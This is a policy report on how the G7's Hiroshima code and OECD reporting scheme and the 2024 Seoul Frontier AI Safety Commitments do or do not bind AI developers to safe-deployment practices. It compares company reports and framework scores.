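# The G7 and Safe-Deployment Commitments by AI Developers

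## How the G7 works and what could bind an AI developer

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part in its meetings. Six of the members first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, in France, to coordinate economic policy after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research institute, puts the seven countries' combined output in 2025 at about $55 trillion, or some 45 per cent of the world economy. The leaders meet at a yearly summit, and their ministers meet in between. Their texts, at first about economics, now also cover wars, migration, health and the environment. The leaders issued a text on artificial intelligence in 2018, and in 2023 the G7 drew up a code of conduct for organisations that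 develop advanced AI.

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release. The G7 cannot make law, so whether it or a similar forum can get developers to keep promises about safe release depends on how the G7 produces its texts and on what others then do with them. What happens when safe release is missing from a meeting's agenda, or from the text that the governments adopt, depends on the same two things.

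### How a text comes about

The G7 has "no legal existence", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), and it has no permanent secretariat. Each calendar year, one member holds the presidency, hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings, provides the resources and decides which outside countries to invite. Canada held the presidency in 2025 and France in 2026; the United States takes over in 2027.

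The host also picks the themes. France divided the 2026 work into seven tracks, each under one set of ministers: foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs. Frontier AI does not fit into any one track. When the digital ministers met online in October 2026, the French chair listed four existing groups across digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs that could help coordinate on frontier AI, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*.

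The leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, do the bargaining. Peter Boehm, Canada's sherpa for the 2018 summit at Charlevoix, Quebec, describes the job in *The value of the G7* (2019). Working groups of officials supply material on each theme, and the sherpas negotiate the wording, which is supposed to be mostly settled before the leaders arrive. At Charlevoix, the negotiation still ran through the first night of the summit. The Canadians had wondered whether to attempt a joint communiqué, because the governments disagreed so deeply on climate, trade and Iran that a common text might have meant very little. They decided to try, but kept a statement in the chair's own name in reserve. They also settled seven separate agreements beforehand, including one on AI, so that these would not depend on agreement on the main text.

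G7 members don't vote, and a joint text needs every member's consent. Boehm thinks the method's greatest drawback is that one uncooperative member can spoil the others' work. His examples are the summits of 2017 and 2018, where the United States refused at the last moment to join the rest on climate change. After the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, President Trump also disowned the finished communiqué on Twitter.

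A veto only blocks texts issued in every member's name, so the other members can still issue their own. At Charlevoix, the other members adopted an Ocean Plastics Charter without the United States and Japan. A host can also introduce part of a contested subject under another name. Canada, for example, proposed work on healthy oceans and coastal resilience because it wanted a united G7 and knew that the United States had rejected the Paris climate agreement.

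### What each meeting leaves on record

A declaration is a text that all members have agreed to, whatever its title. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, listed nine texts that the leaders had adopted unanimously at their June summit in Évian, some called "statements", some "declarations" and some "calls". Members can remind a government of what it agreed to, but no court will enforce it.

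A chair's statement, or chair's summary, is the presidency's own account of a discussion, and the other members need not agree to it. The 2025 summit at Kananaskis, Alberta, produced both a chair's summary and six joint statements. Prime Minister Mark Carney had asked for short joint statements on single subjects because, as The Logic reported, a dispute over Ukraine could have derailed one long communiqué. The United States wanted weaker wording on Ukraine than the other members did, and the leaders issued no joint statement on the subject. According to Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025), a Canadian official said Canada would put the stronger wording into the chair's text.

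A chair's summary is easy to mistake for a text that all G7 members approved. The *Chair's Summary* of the G7 (2025) includes the sentence "G7 Leaders are resolute in exploring all options to maximize pressure on Russia", and little besides the heading indicates that Canada could publish this without anyone else's approval. News coverage can blur the difference further. According to 春夏冬's account of the chair's statement, ministers at the online meeting of October 2026 discussed measures that AI providers could take before and during release, and a new high-level group was one option among several. Jiji Press reported the same meeting under the headline *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, which presents the discussion as a commitment.

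A working lunch produces no agreed text by itself, and the public learns only what the participants choose to disclose, as with the leaders' lunch with AI executives at Évian. Private meetings on the sidelines leave even less of a record. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) relied on unnamed diplomatic sources, who called the Évian conversations about sharing American models "delicate and evolving". Nobody can later hold a government to an anonymous remark like this.

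### Three senses of "off the agenda"

A subject is off the agenda, in the simplest sense, when the host leaves it out of the programme. France did this with climate change at the environment ministers' meeting in Paris in April 2026. "If I had tackled the issue head-on, there would have been no G7," the French ecology minister, Monique Barbut, told reporters, according to AFP's *France says climate nixed from G7 talks to avoid spat with US* (2026). CTV News carried her explanation that some partners might have left. France expected the United States to object and dropped the subject first, so the power to block a text also affects which subjects are discussed.

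The phrase can also mean that leaders or ministers discuss a subject but adopt no text on it, as clearly happened with Ukraine at Kananaskis. The lack of a text is poor evidence that the governments were indifferent, but it leaves no agreed wording to quote to them later. Frontier AI at Évian is a mixed case. The leaders discussed it over lunch, and none of the nine texts on Macron's list has AI in its title, but they did agree some wording on it. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes a joint statement in which they said they would task finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. This task places no demands on developers.

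The third sense is the easiest to overlook because the text does mention the subject. In their declaration of 29 May, the G7 digital ministers recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities (G7, 2026). They commended a voluntary reporting scheme and announced further discussions, but set no condition that a developer must meet before releasing a model. Addressing companies directly does not create such a condition either. In *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the Évian leaders "call on" digital service providers to develop age checks and safer designs. A provider that ignores the call breaks no promise of its own, and it breaks no rule unless a national law requires the same thing.

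### What a safe-deployment commitment contains

A safe-deployment commitment is a promise about what a developer must do before or during deployment. Deployment is wider than a public launch. A company also deploys a model when its own staff put it to work or when selected customers get access, and a promise about "public release" leaves those earlier stages uncovered. The usual contents are these:

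- Tests before release. The developer sets the model dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a protected network, and measures how far it gets.
- Independent evaluation. People outside the company run tests of their own or check the company's results.
- Capability thresholds. The developer fixes in advance a level of ability, for instance real help in making a biological weapon, at which stricter safeguards apply.
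- Incident reports. The developer informs authorities, and perhaps other companies, when a model has caused serious harm or come close to it.
- Withholding a model. The developer keeps the model back, or withdraws it, if the safeguards are not good enough.

The items depend on one another. A test result has no consequence unless someone has decided beforehand what score is too high, and that threshold has no effect if the developer may still release a model that exceeds it. Outsiders can also check some items far better than others. They can read a published evaluation, but they will rarely hear of an incident that the company did not report.

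A recent example is the Paris call for AI safety and security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting that Macron convened. It is not a G7 text. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the developers committed to publish the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models and to set up ways of shutting them down. The signatories also promised to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents.

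### Three routes to a developer

A developer can become subject to a safe-deployment commitment in three ways. The company can make the commitment itself. Governments can agree on a norm, which each then enacts domestically. Or states can conclude a treaty and apply it to the companies under their authority. The table shows how each route would apply to a duty not to release a model until an independent body has tested it.

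| Route | Who promises | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The developer, to the public | An evaluator to whom the developer grants access; the press and researchers from outside | Criticism and lost trust; no legal penalty for the breach itself |
| Norm enacted at home | Governments, to one another; national law then puts the duty on the developer | A regulator or testing institute with legal powers | For the developer, a fine or an order to withdraw the model, as the law provides; for a government that never passes the law, embarrassment |
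| Treaty | States, to one another, in binding form | National authorities check companies; the other parties or a treaty body check states | For the developer, the penalty in national law; for the state, a legal claim or whatever remedy the treaty contains |

On every route, the duty requires a developer to test its model but not to pass the test. A developer could get an alarming result, release the model the next day and still have kept its commitment. To prevent this, the commitment would need to set a threshold for test results and require the developer to withhold any model that exceeds it.

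A pledge is the quickest of the three because no parliament has to approve it. It also leaves the most to the company, which can choose the evaluator and decide how much time and access to the model the evaluator gets. If the company skips the test, the pledge gives no authority the power to stop the release. A company that falsely claims to have tested might break laws against misleading the public, but the offence would be the false claim rather than the skipped test. The French presidency's communiqué on the Paris call had no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

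When a G7 norm relies on national law to bind developers, the weak point is enactment. A G7 declaration does not oblige any parliament to act, and the seven governments can each pass a different law or none at all. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported. National law is also limited by territory. A country can forbid the sale of an untested model in its own market, which matters to a developer that wants customers there, but it has much less control over what a foreign developer does with the model in the developer's own country.

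A treaty would require the states that join it, but no others, to enact the norm. The G7 has no legal existence, so its members would have to sign as separate states. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, although presidents often conclude less formal agreements without that step.

Real texts combine these routes. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" and to accept independent third-party evaluation. The first commitment takes its content from national rules, so it adds a public promise to obey a strict standard where a national authority has set one, but has very little content where none has.

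### Why it matters that most leading developers are American

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, all headquartered in the United States, signed the Paris call. Canada and France were the only G7 governments that had signed, and the list remained open. The US government had not signed, although ABC Color reported that its Treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as three of the most powerful AI companies. The first two are American, and DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American group. The other members have developers too, including France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, but KSAT describes the European and Japanese firms at the Évian lunch as smaller. If the other six members enacted a duty and the United States did not, it would bind the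 leading companies only where they do business abroad. A charter that the United States did not sign, like the one on ocean plastics, would have the same weakness.

The United States has already used its authority over these companies. In June 2026, days before the Évian summit, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the need for this but took both models offline. The order concerned foreign access and national security and did not require testing before release. Still, one government stopped the deployment of two frontier models without any pledge, norm or treaty, while the French president could only plead for access.

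The same government also influences the G7's agenda. Like any member, it can refuse to consent to a text, and a host that expects a refusal may leave the subject out, as France did with climate. It will be the host itself in 2027. This concentration could also help anyone who wants a binding duty, because one government's agreement would cover most of the leading developers at once. It would not cover Chinese developers, because China, the only other major AI power according to KSAT, is not a G7 member.

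## The Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting scheme

The G7's most detailed text on what developers should do before they release a model is a voluntary code of conduct from Japan's presidency in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, the leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) to work on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. They agreed on the code in October. Since 2025, developers have been able to answer a public questionnaire about how they follow it.

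### From the summit to the questionnaire

In September 2023 the digital ministers promised to write guiding principles for organisations that develop, deploy or use advanced AI, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). One proposed principle was that developers should publicly report a model's capabilities and limits, and which uses are inappropriate. The National Law Review reported that on 30 October the leaders announced they had agreed on the principles and the code. The code gives developers more detailed advice than the principles do. The ministers endorsed both on 1 December as part of a wider package.

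No company signed the code. It uses the phrase "organizations commit" several times, but its introduction says only that organisations "may endorse" it. A few months later, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) noted that companies had not agreed to the code as they had to national commitments, though it might still become the basis for a global agreement.

The governments made one promise of their own in the code, to propose tools for monitoring whether organisations follow it. This took longer than writing the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the next step to a ministers' meeting in Trento, Italy, in March 2024. The G7 then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for ways to monitor "voluntary application" of the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence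 process* (2024). The OECD is an intergovernmental body in Paris that does research and sets standards on economic policy. It tested a questionnaire that summer, and the G7 agreed on the final version at the end of the year, according to Japan's communications ministry, 総務省. The questionnaire opened for answers on 7 February 2025, more than fifteen months after the code was published.

### What the code asks of developers

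The code contains eleven actions. Outsiders can check some of them far more easily than others.

| Action | What the developer should do | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before and during deployment | Published test results, and any tests that outsiders ran themselves; not the tests that the company left out |
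| 2 | Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment | Whether a channel for reporting flaws exists, and how a public model behaves; not how the company handles most reports |
| 3 | Publicly report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | Whether a report exists and what it covers |
| 4 | Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments and researchers | Very little, because most of these exchanges are private |
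| 5 | Write, apply and disclose policies on governance and risk | Whether the policy is public; not whether staff follow it |
| 6 | Protect models against theft, hacking and insiders | Very little until a breach becomes known |
| 7 | Mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where feasible | Much of it, by examining what the model produces |
| 8 | Give priority to research on risks and ways to reduce them | Published research; not its share of the budget |
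| 9 | Give priority to AI for problems such as climate, health and education | Individual projects; not their priority |
| 10 | Help to develop and use technical standards | Membership of standards bodies, and any certificates |
| 11 | Manage training data and protect personal data and intellectual property | Little, where the company keeps its training data secret |

The first four actions of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* are the most relevant to release. Under action 1, developers should combine their own tests with independent external ones and repeat them at several stages, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm. The dangers to test for include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,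 offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

Under action 2, developers should watch for misuse after release and are encouraged to reward outsiders who report flaws. Under action 3, they should publish a report "for all new significant releases", with details of the safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming. Under action 4, they should share evaluation reports, and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, with other developers and, "as appropriate", with public authorities.

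The code covers testing, independent evaluation and incident reports, but it has no capability threshold. A developer whose model turns out to be useful for making a biological weapon should apply "appropriate mitigation", but decides for itself what is appropriate. The code comes closest to a duty to withhold a model in its introduction, which says that organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". But the code does not define a substantial risk or name anyone to judge it, so a developer accused of releasing a dangerous model can reply that the risk was not substantial.

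Most of the actions have similar qualifiers, which would make a breach hard to establish even for someone who knew everything happening inside the company. Action 3 is the clearest exception, because anyone can see when a developer has released an important new model without a report.

### How the questionnaire works

An organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. It does not have to be a frontier developer. The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* linked these questions to the code, with the section on identifying risks covering actions 1, 4, 6 and 10. Most questions required free-text answers. One asked how the organisation tests whether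 a model is fit to move "beyond the development stage", and another was a yes-or-no question about whether it uses incident reports to identify risks.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes the reporting procedure. An organisation answers every question and attests that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has left no question blank and that its links open, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name. It may also ask for supporting information that stays private. The organisation must report again at least every twelve months.

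Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear on an OECD web page, under what the OECD calls the HAIP Brand. A developer that seeks this listing therefore publicly promises to follow the code, which no company had done when the G7 adopted it. But the OECD warns that the listing does not certify compliance with the code.

The penalty for breaking the promise is removal from the page. The OECD may delist an organisation that stops reporting, ignores requests for more information, knowingly gives inaccurate answers or acts inconsistently with its own report. For example, it could delist a developer that reported always testing models before release and then skipped the tests. Someone else would first have to discover the skipped tests, because OECD staff do not look for them. Developers that have never reported do not face this penalty, since they are not listed.

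### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a second version of the reporting scheme on 28 May 2026, after trying it out with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). The G7 digital ministers commended it when they met in Paris the next day. The new version distinguishes between companies that train models, build applications on them or deploy them, so that each can concentrate on the questions that fit its role. It also takes account of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A simpler format is meant to attract smaller firms in particular. The seven sections are the same as before, but some questions have changed and the answers now mix multiple choice with free text, according to 総務省's *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*.

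Fixed options should make companies' answers easier to compare. They also let a company disclose very little, since a ticked box gives less detail than even a vague paragraph.

*Unmitigated?* (2026) examined what the world's 100 largest companies, most of which do not develop frontier AI, publish about their measures against AI risks. It found that 71 reported some measure but rarely linked it to a particular risk. According to the paper, Version 2.0 improves on the first but leaves another gap, because it still does not ask an organisation which risks it faces or which measure addresses which risk. This link matters a great deal for a frontier developer. A filter that blocks hateful language, for example, does nothing about a model's ability to break into a computer network, so a reader needs to know which of these risks a company's safeguard addresses.

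### Which frontier developers answered

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and six more organisations had reported by the end of that year. On 2 October 2026 it published 31 reports from the second round, and four more followed in November.

Most of these organisations do not train frontier models, so the rise from 19 to 31 is a poor measure of how many frontier developers take part. The 31 include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in South Korea that also took part in the first round. Nine are French, up from none in the first round, probably in part because France held the presidency and the launch was in Paris. 春夏冬 points out that Japan had seven in both the first publication and October 2026. Neither round includes an organisation listed under the United Kingdom or Italy.

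| Developer | First round (2025) | Second round (to 30 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes, in October | No, despite a pledge |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* confirms that Google took part in the first round. The OECD's list for the second round includes an unnamed American entry, which is probably Google's because the name is also missing where Google's first report should be.

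Amazon and Mistral were among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to report under the new version. Only about 20 of them had done so by 30 November, according to a comparison of the OECD's two lists. The others may still report, since the OECD accepts answers at any time, but it had encouraged them to submit by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. Amazon's first report was more than a year old by then. Answering a questionnaire is much easier for a large company than holding back a finished model, so if a company leaves a pledge to report unfulfilled for months, there is some reason to doubt that it would keep a pledge to hold back a model.

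Meta and xAI have not given the standard answers that would allow a comparison with the other developers, and the OECD cannot make them do so. Their absence does not show that they test their models less, and both may publish safety information elsewhere.

### OpenAI's answer on testing before release

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed in the first round, describes how the company tests whether a model is ready to leave development. OpenAI uses both people and automated tools for red-teaming and draws on a network of outside experts. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model for several months. The report also names outside bodies that have tested OpenAI's models, including the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent organisations,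 METR and Apollo.

OpenAI has put specific claims on record and attested to their accuracy. If the organisations it names had never tested anything, they could say so. The answer also links to system cards, the documents OpenAI publishes with its models, which include some of the findings.

In its answer, OpenAI does not say what the testers of GPT-4o found, or whether it changed or delayed the release because of their findings. METR and Apollo also tested o1, but OpenAI does not say there how long they had or whether they thought that was enough time. OpenAI reports their findings "where possible and relevant", and the company decides what is relevant. The GPT-4o example does not oblige OpenAI to give its next model as many months of testing.

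Another answer in the same report mentions the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A model that scores "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before further development. These requirements are stricter than anything in the Hiroshima code. But OpenAI wrote the framework, scores the models and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, so a reader can't tell from the report whether the company has met its own requirements.

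Anthropic (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which directs the reader to a section of the company's website on internal and external risk assessments. It answers most of the other questions in the same way. The website may well contain more than OpenAI's paragraphs do, but Anthropic can rewrite it at any time without changing the report on the OECD's site. Readers cannot tell from these two answers which company tests its models more thoroughly.

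### What analysts found in the first reports

In *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), Perset and Fialho Esposito summarised the first 20 reports for the OECD. Organisations with highly capable models had introduced capability thresholds, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, and larger technology firms had more advanced methods of evaluation. Few organisations had made much progress on technical marks for AI-generated content. Several participants said that writing the report had clarified responsibilities within the company and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. These findings show only what the companies say they do, and they could make the field look more careful than it is because some companies did not take part.

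Bogen and Kerry work at two American research organisations, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Brookings Institution. With colleagues, they read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed people from companies, civil society and the group that designed the questionnaire. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with information on specific models, and one focused mainly on models.

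This last finding shows that the questionnaire does not match the code. Action 3 calls for a report on each significant release, while the questionnaire produces at most one report a year on the whole organisation. A developer that releases several models in a year might describe its usual testing procedure accurately and still leave out the one model that it rushed to market.

Bogen and colleagues also found that most answers were hard to verify. Organisations described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not separate measures already in use from those they were only planning or piloting. This was partly because many of the questionnaire's questions took the form "does your organisation do this?", which a company could answer without explaining how. Developers of the most capable models had more staff to write answers than smaller organisations, but sometimes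 gave less detail and pointed to their own policy documents instead.

About half of the survey's respondents knew of the scheme but not its details. Respondents chose to take part, and researchers were the largest group, so the figure is weak evidence of how well known the scheme is among the companies and customers who might use it.

### Whether public answers put pressure on developers

Defenders of the scheme argue that even without OECD audits, a company has a reason to improve its practices before reporting them if it must answer the same questions as its competitors, in public and under its own name. A business choosing between two AI suppliers can compare their reports, and researchers and governments can see what has become normal in the industry. The OECD article calls the scheme a "quiet but significant revolution" and describes transparency as becoming a norm.

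Such pressure works only if somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one, but participants told the OECD that they strongly objected to any ranking of reports. Researchers at the University of Tokyo, who interviewed 11 participating organisations, met the same objection when they proposed a system of ranking or scores. The companies have an obvious interest in avoiding a low rank, but one of their arguments is reasonable. If nobody verifies the answers, a ranking would reward the better writers, and a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that hides it.

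Verification would remove much of this problem. Bogen and colleagues recommend a modest form, in which organisations disclose whether anyone has independently audited parts of their report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. The OECD would not need its own inspectors. Readers could at least tell which claims had been audited, and a developer that declined every audit would have to do so publicly.

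At an event in Paris in February 2025, Sara Hooker, vice president of research at Cohere, questioned how much voluntary commitments would achieve in the long run, MLex reported. But she was interested in the Hiroshima scheme because it standardised some of the questions. Cohere had concentrated on privacy, security and languages, while other developers worried more about long-term risks. Without common questions, a government would have little basis for comparing their safety efforts.

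The common questions could also be a basis for law. The code asks organisations to follow its actions "while governments develop" more lasting rules, so the G7 expected firmer rules to follow. A parliament could adopt the questionnaire, make the answers compulsory and let a regulator demand proof. It would still have to add the threshold that the code lacks, or developers would only have to describe their tests truthfully. The European Union has a separate code of practice linked to its own AI law.

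Many governments outside the G7 now support the process. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which began in May 2024, had 69 countries and the European Union as members by August 2026, according to 春夏冬, and 52 companies and organisations as partners that October. A country that joins signals support for the aims of the process but does not have to apply the code to its developers. The group's action plan of March 2026 covers one year of voluntary work. 総務省's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* lists workshops on the reporting scheme and seminars with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

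The plan also calls for Japan's communications ministry, a Singaporean government agency and the Korean preparatory school to study how the scheme fits with national rules on AI. If the two fitted well, a country could accept a Hiroshima report as meeting part of its legal requirements, and a false answer might then carry a legal penalty. The G7 chair's statement of October 2026 also lists the scheme among existing work that members could build on. For now, the OECD states on its website that taking part does not count as complying with any other framework.

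## The pledges companies made at Seoul in 2024

No company signed the Hiroshima code when the G7 adopted it in October 2023. Less than seven months later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Unlike the Hiroshima code, these include thresholds for intolerable risk and a promise to hold back any model whose risk the company cannot keep below them. The commitments are not a G7 text, but all the G7 governments attended the summit. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists all seven, and the European Union, among the parties to the leaders' declaration.

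### From Bletchley to Seoul

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 leaders announced the Hiroshima code. Before the summit, the British government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", which means managing risk step by step as models become more capable. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists policies from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

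At the summit, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met the main AI developers. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that new models need testing for dangerous capabilities before and after deployment, and governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders do some of the testing. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. But the record of the session is a chair's statement, which set no deadline for any developer to hand over a model.

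Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British institute this access. The institute had no legal power to require it.

The Seoul commitments followed a month later. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government's announcement *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* drew attention to the companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, which are outside the G7.

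Four more companies, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025. Two of China's best-known developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed.

### How the promise works

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the pledges. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose those thresholds, and give examples. It would assess its models against them before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would also say in advance how it would reduce the risks and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. Each company was to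 publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Suppose a developer decides that it would be intolerable for its model to help someone with basic laboratory training make a dangerous virus, and its tests show that the model gives such help. The developer adds filters to block the relevant answers, then asks specialists to get round them. If the specialists fail, the developer may conclude that the remaining risk is below the threshold and release the model. If they succeed and the developer has no better safeguard, its pledge is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

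The threshold applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, so a company can release a model with dangerous abilities and still meet its commitments. The company also chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards. The commitments say that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and that home governments should have input into thresholds "as appropriate". But they don't establish an inspector or a penalty, and a company only has to explain how outsiders take part in its assessments, "if at all".

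At the end of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies' thresholds were supposed to align with relevant international agreements, so thresholds agreed by governments would have given outsiders a common standard to measure companies against. Companies instead set their own thresholds in the frameworks they published.

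Under another clause, which matters for later events, the companies' approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies tell the public and give their reasons.

### Who published a framework

The deadline was 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit, where governments focused more on adopting AI than on its dangers. In March, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered nine policies that companies had added since its previous comparison. METR, which tests OpenAI's models, also keeps an index of these documents. The table shows the status of the twenty signatories by late 2025.

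| What the company had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on devices. Neither document is a plan for managing severe risks from a frontier model, at least as METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes IBM's. An earlier version of that index listed NVIDIA among the companies without a framework, but a later update removed NVIDIA from the list.

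All three Chinese signatories are in the bottom row, as is Mistral, which also did not fulfill its 2026 pledge to answer the Hiroshima questionnaire. A missing framework is the easiest breach of the Seoul commitments to prove, because the promise had a deadline and anyone can look for the document. Yet the six companies have faced little more than criticism. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the signatories in a public tracker, and Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reported the group's complaint that many had not kept their commitments.

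The pledge probably caused some companies to write a framework, since it is hard to explain otherwise why nine policies appeared in the months around the deadline. It deserves less credit for the best-known frameworks. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

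The most detailed independent assessment comes from SaferAI, a French organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. A company got 0 per cent on a criterion its framework did not mention and 100 per cent for an exemplary treatment. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

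| Company | Overall score | Score for risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

A company that adopted its competitors' best provision on each criterion would score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median of 18 per cent. Most companies could therefore promise much more by using provisions that already exist. The gap is widest in governance, where banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Only Anthropic's framework describes a dedicated executive for risk.

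The marks are low, but the standard is stricter than the Seoul text, so a low mark does not in itself mean that a company broke its promise. The researchers judged only the frameworks, not what the companies do in practice. The ranking also depends on what assessors count. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

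The findings in the right-hand column bear directly on what the companies promised. They cover how a company defines the risk it will accept and how it measures whether a model exceeds it, which is the core of the Seoul mechanism. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent for defining tolerable risk in a way that outsiders could verify. Companies usually used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without stating what would count. The signatories had also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, found no such explanation from OpenAI, and found that Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving details.

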